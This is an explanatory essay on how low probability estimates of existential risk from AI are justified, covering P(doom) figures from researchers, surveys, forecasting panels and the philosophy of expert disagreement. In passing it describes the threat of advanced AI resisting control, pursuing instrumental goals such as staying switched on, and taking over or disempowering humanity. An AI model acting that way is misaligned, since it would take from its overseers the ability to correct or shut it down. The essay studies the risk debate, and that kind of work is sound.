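# Low estimates of existential risk from AI: how small probabilities are justified and when expert disagreement should change them

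## What a low estimate of AI risk says, and what it disagrees with

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or otherwise permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. This has never happened, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases. People who discuss the risk instead state their credence in it, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, informally called P(doom). Published figures cover nearly the whole scale. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, while Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0%.

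These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) reported that his post had over 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried both posts, along with one from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, who thought extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling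 with our lives”*, noted that Marks was writing in a personal capacity.

The reception was mostly hostile or incredulous. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people read Hubinger's reply as a public-relations blunder or as fear marketing by a company weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation. Part of the trouble was that AI labs and the public understood "10%" differently. People in a lab can use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but to the public it sounded like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

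At the other end, Grey and Segerie list Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at below 0.01%. *List of p(doom) values*, from the campaign group PauseAI, adds his comment that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid. LeCun gave a reason in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, saying that he sees no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over, even among humans. In May 2026, he was still arguing in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* that the current wave of AI does not differ in kind from earlier technological revolutions.

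A reader who thinks the chance is about 0.1% believes that Hubinger's figure is at least a hundred times too high and that LeCun's is at least ten times too low, although the disagreement with LeCun tends to go unnoticed. Both men know far more about AI than the reader does, and Hubinger works at a company whose staff see models before the public does. Whether the reader should revise the 0.1%, and by how much, depends partly on what would count as evidence and partly on whether the three figures are estimates of the same thing.

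### Odds and evidence

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1−p). A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a credence of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. They are useful because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a credence in the light of evidence, becomes a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

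The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an airline loses one suitcase in a hundred, so a passenger waiting at the belt starts with odds of 1 to 99 that their bag is lost. The belt has now delivered 90% of the bags that were on the plane, but not this one. A lost bag had a 100% chance of not appearing by now, and a bag on the plane had a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.1, or 10, and the new odds are 10 to 99, a credence of about 9%. If the belt had delivered 99% of the bags, the ratio would be 100 and the new odds would be 100 to 99, or about even.

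The disagreement over Hubinger's post can be seen as one about a likelihood ratio. If Anthropic's staff would talk of extinction whether or not a catastrophe was coming, because such talk impresses investors, then the ratio is close to 1 and the post should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. One reason to doubt that reading is that Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to get one, which is an awkward admission before a stock market listing. Axios, after months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, also thought it reckless not to take them seriously.

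Hubinger's sincerity shows that he believes the figure, but the reader still has to judge how often people in his position would come to believe it even if no catastrophe were coming. The reader also risks double counting. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given figures of 10% or more well before September, and Nolan pointed out that Hubinger's was close to a result from a 2022 survey of researchers. A reader who had already taken these into account learned little from another similar estimate.

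To raise an estimate from 0.1% to 10%, the reader needs evidence that is about 111 times more probable if the catastrophe will happen than if it won't.

Surviving the next decade would be only weak evidence that existential risk from AI is low. Someone might today be evenly split between a ten-year risk of 10% and one of 0.1%. Humanity reaches 2036 with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.999 under the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.11. On that evidence alone, this person would end the decade only about 53% confident in the lower estimate. Settling the question sooner will require other evidence, such as how AI systems behave as they grow more capable.

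### Which outcome, and by when

"Doom" covers at least three different outcomes. The narrowest is extinction. Existential catastrophe is wider because it also includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but never regain control over their future. A global catastrophe, in the forecasting studies that use the term, is an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Grey and Segerie use a similar threshold of roughly 10% of the world's population affected, with eventual recovery possible, and give the Black Death as an example of that scale. Disempowerment and global catastrophe can each happen without the other. An AI-designed pandemic might kill a billion people and leave a civilisation that rebuilds, and people might permanently lose control without anyone being killed.

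Even the same person's estimate can change a great deal with the choice of outcome. Domain experts in one forecasting study, as PauseAI notes, gave 3% for existential risk from AI and 12% for an AI catastrophe. Published figures for Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, seem to contradict each other. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reports his estimate for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, which others round up to 50%. Christiano had not changed his mind. The larger figure is his probability that humanity somehow does irreversible damage to its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which includes many outcomes in which most people are still alive.

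Estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, a little over four years away, and Hubinger of the next ten years. Hinton's 10–20%, in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, is for extinction within three decades. Other estimates run to 2100, and many have no date, as PauseAI complains of its own list. Axios' article on the Anthropic posts opened by saying the researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline but not Hubinger's.

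Some arithmetic shows how much that slip matters. If a 10% risk over ten years were spread evenly and continued at the same rate, it would come to about 4% by the end of 2030, 23% by the end of 2050 and 54% by the end of 2100. The reader's 0.1% would become 0.04%, 0.24% and 0.74%. A person can therefore give 0.1% for the next ten years and 0.7% for the period to 2100 without inconsistency. The even spread is an artificial assumption, and Hubinger would presumably reject it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he considers present risks low, which puts most of the danger in the later years and makes the figure for 2030 lower still.

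Speakers also sometimes leave out the conditions on their estimates. Maxwell described the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", but the sentence that Axios quoted doesn't include that qualification. More often, the unstated condition is that somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving before the deadline and a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, that person's overall estimate is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. A colleague who is certain that superintelligence will arrive by then, but agrees about everything else, would say 5%. They disagree only about when superintelligence will arrive, not how dangerous it would be, so arguing about alignment wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

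Two estimates of the same outcome by the same deadline can still differ in whether they take other people's opinions into account. Hinton said in 2024 that he put the existential threat above 50% based on his own view of the arguments, but at 10–20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew. A sceptic comparing numbers with him would need to know which kind of estimate each of them was giving.

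Hubinger and LeCun really do disagree, by a factor of a thousand or more, even though they answered different questions. A narrower event can never be more probable than a wider one that contains it, so extinction by 2036 is at most as likely as extinction by 2100, which is at most as likely as existential catastrophe by 2100. When the higher number is for the wider event, as with 12% for a catastrophe and 0.1% for extinction, the two people may agree entirely. But Hubinger gave his high number for about the narrowest of these events, the death of all humans within ten years. LeCun's low number has no deadline, and whatever he meant by doom, it presumably included everyone dying. If both had answered the same question, the gap between their estimates could only be wider.

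The reader's 0.1% is harder to interpret, since a private hunch rarely specifies an outcome and a date. It directly conflicts with Hubinger's estimate if it refers to extinction within ten years, and conflicts even more if it refers to any existential catastrophe by 2100.

### Why small probabilities need a ratio scale

Risk estimates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% require very different amounts of evidence to justify. People tend to hear all three as "almost certainly not", and they would be hard to tell apart on a chart running from 0 to 100.

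| Credence | Chance | Odds | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1,111 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 111 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 11 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 1 |

Estimates of 0.01% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but moving from the lower to the higher takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 101. Moving from 50% to 51%, a slightly larger change in percentage points, takes a ratio of only 1.04. People at 0.01% and 1% may both be called "sceptics", but in what they must believe about the evidence, someone at 1% is closer to someone at 10% than to someone at 0.01%.

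The ratio scale measures evidence, so it is the scale needed for judging whether a belief is reasonable or how far testimony should shift it. It doesn't measure how much is at stake. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%. Plain percentage points are therefore useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

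The compromise between two estimates also depends on the scale used to average them. Suppose Hubinger's estimate is exactly 10% and LeCun's is exactly 0.01%. The average of the percentages is about 5%, which is about half of Hubinger's figure and five hundred times LeCun's. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 0.33%, only about three times the reader's original estimate.

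Verbal estimates are less precise than numbers here. LeCun has more recently said, in remarks Scribner quotes, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and that any guess is a wild one. Someone who puts nuclear holocaust at 2% could agree and still put doom at 0.1%, ten times the ceiling LeCun once gave. The essay *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate in which LeCun took part, frames the dispute as a choice between "more than 10%" and "1-in-a-gazillion", and traces it largely to whether LeCun's plan for a subservient human-level AI would work. That question may well be the crux between LeCun and his critics, but the framing leaves out the reader at 0.1%, who thinks the danger is neither likely nor negligible and has probably never examined LeCun's design.

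People who have considered that reader's position give four kinds of advice. Some think the reader should move towards the experts' view, because they take disagreement from better-informed people as evidence of a mistake. Others think the reader may keep the low estimate if the reasons for it still look good after considering the experts' arguments. A third group warns that the chance of an error in the reasoning may be larger than 0.1%, in which case the reasoning cannot support so low an estimate. A fourth group would have the reader give no number at all, because they doubt that the evidence supports any particular one.

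## What AI experts estimate, and whether they form a majority

The advice to move towards the experts' view assumes that the experts share one. For AI researchers, the best evidence on whether they do is a survey from October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025). The survey was sent to about 18,500 working email addresses, after a search for everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research, and received 2,778 replies. Each respondent saw one of three questions, assigned at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe.

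| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Nearly all the researchers also answered a question that assumed machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median for extremely bad was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Perhaps the highest answers were lower because the researchers also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

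On that second question, 57.8% of the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction, at 5% or more if such machines arrive. Only 38% put it at 10% or more. On the three extinction questions, between 41% and 51% gave at least 10%, with a narrow majority only when the question was about losing control.

### Why a median of 5% is not a consensus on 5%

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. A median of 5% means that at least half the researchers answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less, but it doesn't show how many answered 5% itself. For example, if ten researchers answered 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, only two of them would have answered 5%, but their median would be 5% and their mean about 16%, almost the same as in the first row of the table.

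The mean is so much higher than the median because probabilities can be far above 5% but cannot go below zero. The researcher at 80% contributes half of the group's mean. If that answer were 20%, the mean would fall from 16% to 10% and the median would not change. If the four lowest answers all dropped to one in a billion, the mean would fall by only about a third of a percentage point. Whether a researcher answers 1% or 0.0001% has almost no effect on either statistic, although moving from one to the other would take evidence strong enough to change the odds by a factor of about ten thousand.

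The real answers were about as scattered as the imaginary ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%. So at least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, and at least one in twenty answered 70% or more.

We can also guess from the published summary how many researchers share the 0.1% estimate of the reader in the earlier examples. Grace and colleagues give the distance between the quartiles, which are the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list from lowest to highest. It was 19 percentage points with no deadline and 19.9 with the hundred-year deadline. People mostly answer in round numbers, so the most likely quartiles are 1% and 20% with no deadline, and 0.1% and 20% with the hundred-year deadline. If that is right, about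 a quarter of the researchers who considered the next hundred years put the risk at 0.1% or lower, which places the reader in a sizable minority.

These answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. The earlier surveys in the series give some idea of how quickly opinion moves. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, researchers moved the date by which they expected an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047. But their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%.

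### How the question changes the answer

In the third row of the table, researchers asked about losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, twice that of researchers asked about AI catastrophe in general, even though loss of control is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. The same thing happened in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. The most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control reminded people of a danger that the general wording left them to think of themselves.

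Forecasts of AI progress in the same survey were even less consistent. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all *tasks* by 2047, and the same chance that machines could take over all *occupations* by 2116, although an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts in general.

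Some critics think the questions are too vague to be worth answering. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that one participant, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. The loss-of-control question comes closer to specifying a mechanism, and it produced higher estimates.

The most troubling result about small probabilities is that the general public's estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, asked college graduates for extinction risks by 2100 in two formats. When it asked for percentages, the median was a few per cent. When it first showed people the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for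 an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 30 million. Grace and colleagues put the gap at almost a millionfold. Without any argument about AI, the change of format and the examples of rare events shifted the median as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of several hundred thousand would.

The researchers' 5% might be just as fragile, though Katja Grace, who led the surveys, gives several reasons to doubt this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. If 5% really meant something tiny, then the many answers of 10% and 50% presumably would too. And if comparison with other rare events reliably lowered estimates, people who had thought longer about AI should give lower figures, because they would have met more such comparisons. But researchers who had thought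 a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

This defends the median fairly well, but the lowest answers much less well. Grace concedes that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a per cent. So the survey is fairly good evidence that half of these researchers see a risk of several per cent, but it can't distinguish those who put the risk at 0.1% from those who put it at one in a million.

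It's also unclear which format gets closer to what people believe, let alone to the truth. People asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers, so 1% can feel like the smallest reasonable answer above zero. People shown a list of freak accidents may treat extinction as another one. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". That applies to a reader's own estimate of 0.1% as much as to survey answers. Someone who chose 0.1% because the risk seemed "well under 1%" might have chosen 1 in 100,000 after reading the odds of being struck by lightning.

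### Who replies

Only 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 invitation took the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate concern in the field.

Among those who replied, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't reply hold that view, it is a minority view in the field as a whole, so a fairly modest difference between the two groups would remove the majority. The concern would be rare only if the difference were much larger. For the share in the whole field to be as low as one in four, only 19% of those who didn't reply could hold the view, a third of the rate among those who replied.

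AI Impacts has evidence that the difference is not that large. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and the organisers offered $50 to people who might otherwise not have taken part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. The best evidence comes from researchers who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of AI, and their median estimate was also 5%.

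Other biases remain, but some work in the opposite direction. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia replied less often than average, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. Women also replied less often and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

Researchers who had thought little about the question also gave a median of 5%. This shows that the survey did not mostly sample worriers, but it also means that for many respondents 5% was close to a first impression. They have real technical knowledge, but it is unclear how much of it went into their estimates.

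Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not the main answer. AI Impacts faults the survey for its 4% response rate. The result is evidence against the idea that researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it has little bearing on how probable they think extinction is. Someone can put extinction at 5% and worry more about disinformation, which they think is happening already. In the 2023 survey, 86% of the researchers who rated a list of dangers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

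Self-selection can be much stronger than critics suspect it is in the researcher survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a survey that asked nearly the same question of people who had come to hear about the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, and their median was in the 40% to 60% range. This survey offered ranges instead of a blank space, used slightly different wording, and took place after more than two further years of AI progress. Still, self-selection among attendees probably explains most of the tenfold gap between the two surveys' medians.

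### Forecasting panels and safety specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every few months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI (more than 10% of people killed) in two versions of the near future. In the slow version, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid version it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

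| Experts' median for an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If two panel members agree with every number in the table but disagree about how fast AI will progress, one's overall estimate could still be several times the other's. Forecasters on both sides agreed in their written comments that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow so large, and some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective laws first.

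The panel thinks smaller accidents are likely. The experts' median probability was 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions, gave 70%, and the public only 35%. Although superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction in the 2022 tournament, they do not expect AI to go smoothly. They seem to disagree with the experts about how likely a serious accident is to lead to human extinction.

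Specialists in AI safety give the highest figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. People invited to such a summit usually already think the risk is substantial.

The answers to the February question are less dramatic than they look because it covered more than extinction from AI. It didn't mention AI, so the answers include nuclear war and every other cause. One attendee attributed most of their estimate to effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment. Another attendee put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that this would not necessarily make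 the future bad.

These specialists may differ from other AI researchers in knowledge or in outlook. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. He asked how far they agreed with various statements and how well they knew certain ideas. One idea was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. It is a standard step in the argument for existential risk. The share of respondents who had never heard of an idea or knew only its name was 63% for instrumental convergence and 33% for the alignment problem. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas.

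Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement about turning AI off, academics 2.9 and people in industry 2.7.

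The survey can't establish that sceptics would worry more if they read more about AI safety. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and people who think the whole approach is misguided have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less about the machine-learning concepts on Field's list. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their averages are rough.

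The survey is more useful as evidence that experts don't divide neatly into believers and deniers. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a researcher who puts the risk at 1% could think that estimates of 50% are exaggerated and that 1% is still far too high to ignore.

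Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that concern has spread well beyond safety specialists, but a majority for a policy doesn't show how likely its supporters think extinction is. A person can want a slowdown at almost any probability of extinction, or for other reasons, such as jobs or cyberattacks.

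### Why language models agree on 10%

Someone who asks a chatbot to estimate existential risk from AI will probably get a figure near 10%. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the first question from the researcher survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much.

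Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments. Language models learn from human writing, including the published polls and much commentary on them, and developers then train them further to answer in approved ways. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. If the models are averaging what people have written, that would also explain why their estimates are so much closer together than people's. Their 10% figure lies between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16%.

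This account doesn't fully explain why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. A typical model gave about 7% at the lowest prices and about 13% at the highest. Kauk suggests that capable models' answers may draw on some information about their own abilities, but the data don't show this, and price is an imperfect measure of capability. A better test would be to train a model on text without any published estimates and then ask it the question. Until someone does that, a chatbot's estimate of 10% should barely change the view of a reader who has already taken the surveys into account, even if many chatbots give the same figure.

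### Which experts a low estimate contradicts

The surveys covered different outcomes and periods, so the reader's 0.1% conflicts with some results more than others. None collected these groups' estimates of the chance of human extinction within ten years.

| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% |
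| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |

If the reader's 0.1% estimate covers any existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years, it conflicts directly with the AI researchers' median of 5%, which is fifty times higher. Moving from 0.1% to 5% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 53. Still, roughly a quarter of the researchers agree with the reader. None of the safety leaders do, since even their lowest answer was fifty times higher than the reader's, though part of each answer was for causes other than AI.

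If the reader means literal extinction, the conflict is harder to measure. The researcher survey did not separate extinction from disempowerment, and AI Impacts suspects, based on respondents' comments, that extinction accounts for a fairly small part of the answers. The expert panel's catastrophe is defined by a death toll far short of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate for existential risk from AI was about a quarter of their estimate for an AI catastrophe. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its medians for 2100 would imply an existential risk of about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. These figures are only a rough guide because the ratio comes from different people answering four years earlier, but they would make the panel's estimates five to twenty-five times the reader's.

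If the reader's 0.1% refers to extinction by 2030, it may not conflict with the typical panel member's view. With slow progress, the panel's median estimate for a much broader range of catastrophes was 0.08%, slightly below the reader's figure. With rapid progress, the median was 1%, so 0.1% would look too low only if more than a tenth of those catastrophes were expected to kill everyone.

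## The case for moving towards the experts

The AI researchers' median estimate is 5%, fifty times the reader's 0.1%. Conciliationism is the view that when you learn that a peer disagrees with you, you should move your credence substantially towards theirs. A peer is someone about as well informed as you are and as likely to be right on the question. Most of the researchers know more about AI than the reader does, so if conciliationism is right, their disagreement seems to call for a bigger change than a peer's would.

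In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, the philosopher David Christensen (2007) makes the case with the example of a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One of them works out in his head that each owes $43, while a friend gets $45. The two have done this many times, and each has been right about equally often when they disagreed. Neither is tired or drunk tonight. Christensen thinks the first diner should now give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence. His own working still looks right to him, but it would look right whether he or his friend had made the mistake.

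### Judging the experts without using your own answer

This verdict rests on a rule called Independence, under which you have to set aside the reasoning behind your own answer when you judge which of you is more likely to be wrong. The diner can't argue that his friend must be wrong because the share is $43 and she said $45. He could trust her answer less if she had drunk a bottle of wine, because that doesn't depend on his calculation. Similarly, anyone can discount a mother's certainty that her son is the best violinist in his school, since parents are known to overrate their children.

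A reader breaks this rule by arguing that the researchers must be poor judges because the risk is obviously tiny. So does a reader who accepts LeCun's point that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to take over and trusts people less for rejecting it, since that point is part of the dispute. The rule still allows the objection that many of the researchers had barely thought about the question, or that people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of AI safety, but the reader then has to pass the same test. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, thinks most attempts to debunk experts fail when someone asks "How are you better?" For example, objecting that some researchers had barely thought about AI does little for a reader who has spent only an afternoon on it.

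*Reflection and Disagreement*, by the philosopher Adam Elga (2006), argues against giving your own view even a little extra weight when you disagree with someone you consider as reliable as yourself. In Elga's example, two friends who regard each other as equally good judges watch a hundred close horse races, disagree about who won each one, and never learn the results. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time, that friend could conclude that they had got about seventy right and were the better judge, even though they had only checked the other's answers against their own. Elga calls this absurd, but it is an easy mistake to make about AI. A sceptic who has read and rejected twenty alarming forecasts may feel that the forecasters have a terrible record before the date of any forecast has arrived.

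Some answers do deserve to be dismissed. If the friend in the restaurant had said $450 each, more than the whole bill, Christensen would let the diner keep his answer of $43. Comparing a share with the total is a far more reliable check than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't made it. Elga reaches the same conclusion by arguing that if you would have decided beforehand to trust your own answer whenever the other person's seemed insane to you, you may trust it now.

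Hubinger's 10% is harder to dismiss than the $450, because plenty of researchers would find 0.1% just as strange. Elga says we should favour neither side when each finds the other's answer insane and past disputes of that kind have gone either way about equally often. AI risk also has no quick, reliable check like looking at the total on the bill.

Being extremely confident doesn't justify dismissing disagreement either. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which each ticket carries three numbers and their sum is the entry. He adds up the numbers on a friend's ticket, finds that the sum doesn't match the winning number, and is more than 99.9999% sure that she has lost. Then she does the addition and announces that she has won. If she isn't joking, his confidence should fall dramatically, because her addition is as reliable as his. Similarly, being 99.9% sure that there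 will be no catastrophe doesn't entitle the reader to dismiss the researchers. That depends on how reliable the reasoning behind the 99.9% is compared with theirs.

### How far to defer to someone who knows more

Elga describes full deference with a simple formula. You treat an adviser as an expert about a claim H if

P(H | the adviser's credence in H is x) = x

If a weather forecaster says the chance of rain is 60%, most people believe it is 60%. This rule needs a correction when you know something the forecaster doesn't. Someone who has been secretly seeding the clouds should believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you defer to in this way a guru. The correction rarely supports a low estimate of AI risk, because few members of the public know anything relevant about AI that the researchers don't.

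Elga also thinks that complete deference is seldom right for real people, because we shouldn't believe even an excellent forecaster who predicts a rain of eggplants. Most cases lie between deferring to a guru and splitting the difference with an equal. Christensen describes one such case, in which two doctors study the same patient. One doctor gives the first diagnosis 65% and the second 35%, and his colleague reverses the figures. If he knows from experience that her judgment is slightly better than his, he should treat the patient according to the diagnosis she favours, which means moving more than halfway towards her view.

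Lewis, who works on catastrophic biological risks, goes much further. He compares the layperson to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, you learn nothing more about the time from the sundial. On this view, readers should give their own impression of AI risk almost no weight and adopt whatever the experts as a group believe.

But atomic clocks agree with one another, while AI researchers' estimates vary widely. Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer when a field is this divided. That is still a reason for the reader to doubt 0.1%, which is a very confident answer, but it supports 5% much less than a real consensus would.

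Strong modesty allows small probabilities. Lewis himself gives about 1 in 100,000 to the claim that cold fusion has ever happened and about 1 in a million to extrasensory perception. Scientists almost unanimously reject both. The reader's estimate has no comparable support, since perhaps a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 0.1% or below.

It can also be unclear whom to defer to. Lewis imagines somebody in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who had the one piece of knowledge that mattered, would have said yes. Safety specialists might be like those physicists, or they might be like philosophers of religion, Lewis's other example, who mostly believe in God although most philosophers don't, very likely because believers are drawn to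 the subject. He suggests checking whether members of one group change their minds after talking to the other, or what a third group with access to both decided.

### When the dispute covers everything nearby

Elga's own theory allows some sceptics not to move towards the experts. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is clever, honest and well informed, but wrong about whether people have souls, when treatment may be withdrawn from dying infants and what part rights play in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, these other judgments give her reason to expect Beth to be wrong about it too. She therefore doesn't regard Beth as a peer on this question, and the theory doesn't require her to move halfway towards Beth's view.

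Elga thinks that if Ann set aside the whole cluster of questions at once, she would lose so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion left about Beth's reliability in ethics. The theory then gives no clear verdict. In *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, Christensen (2011) defends Independence against worries about its consequences, arguing that many less conciliatory theories face some of the same difficulties.

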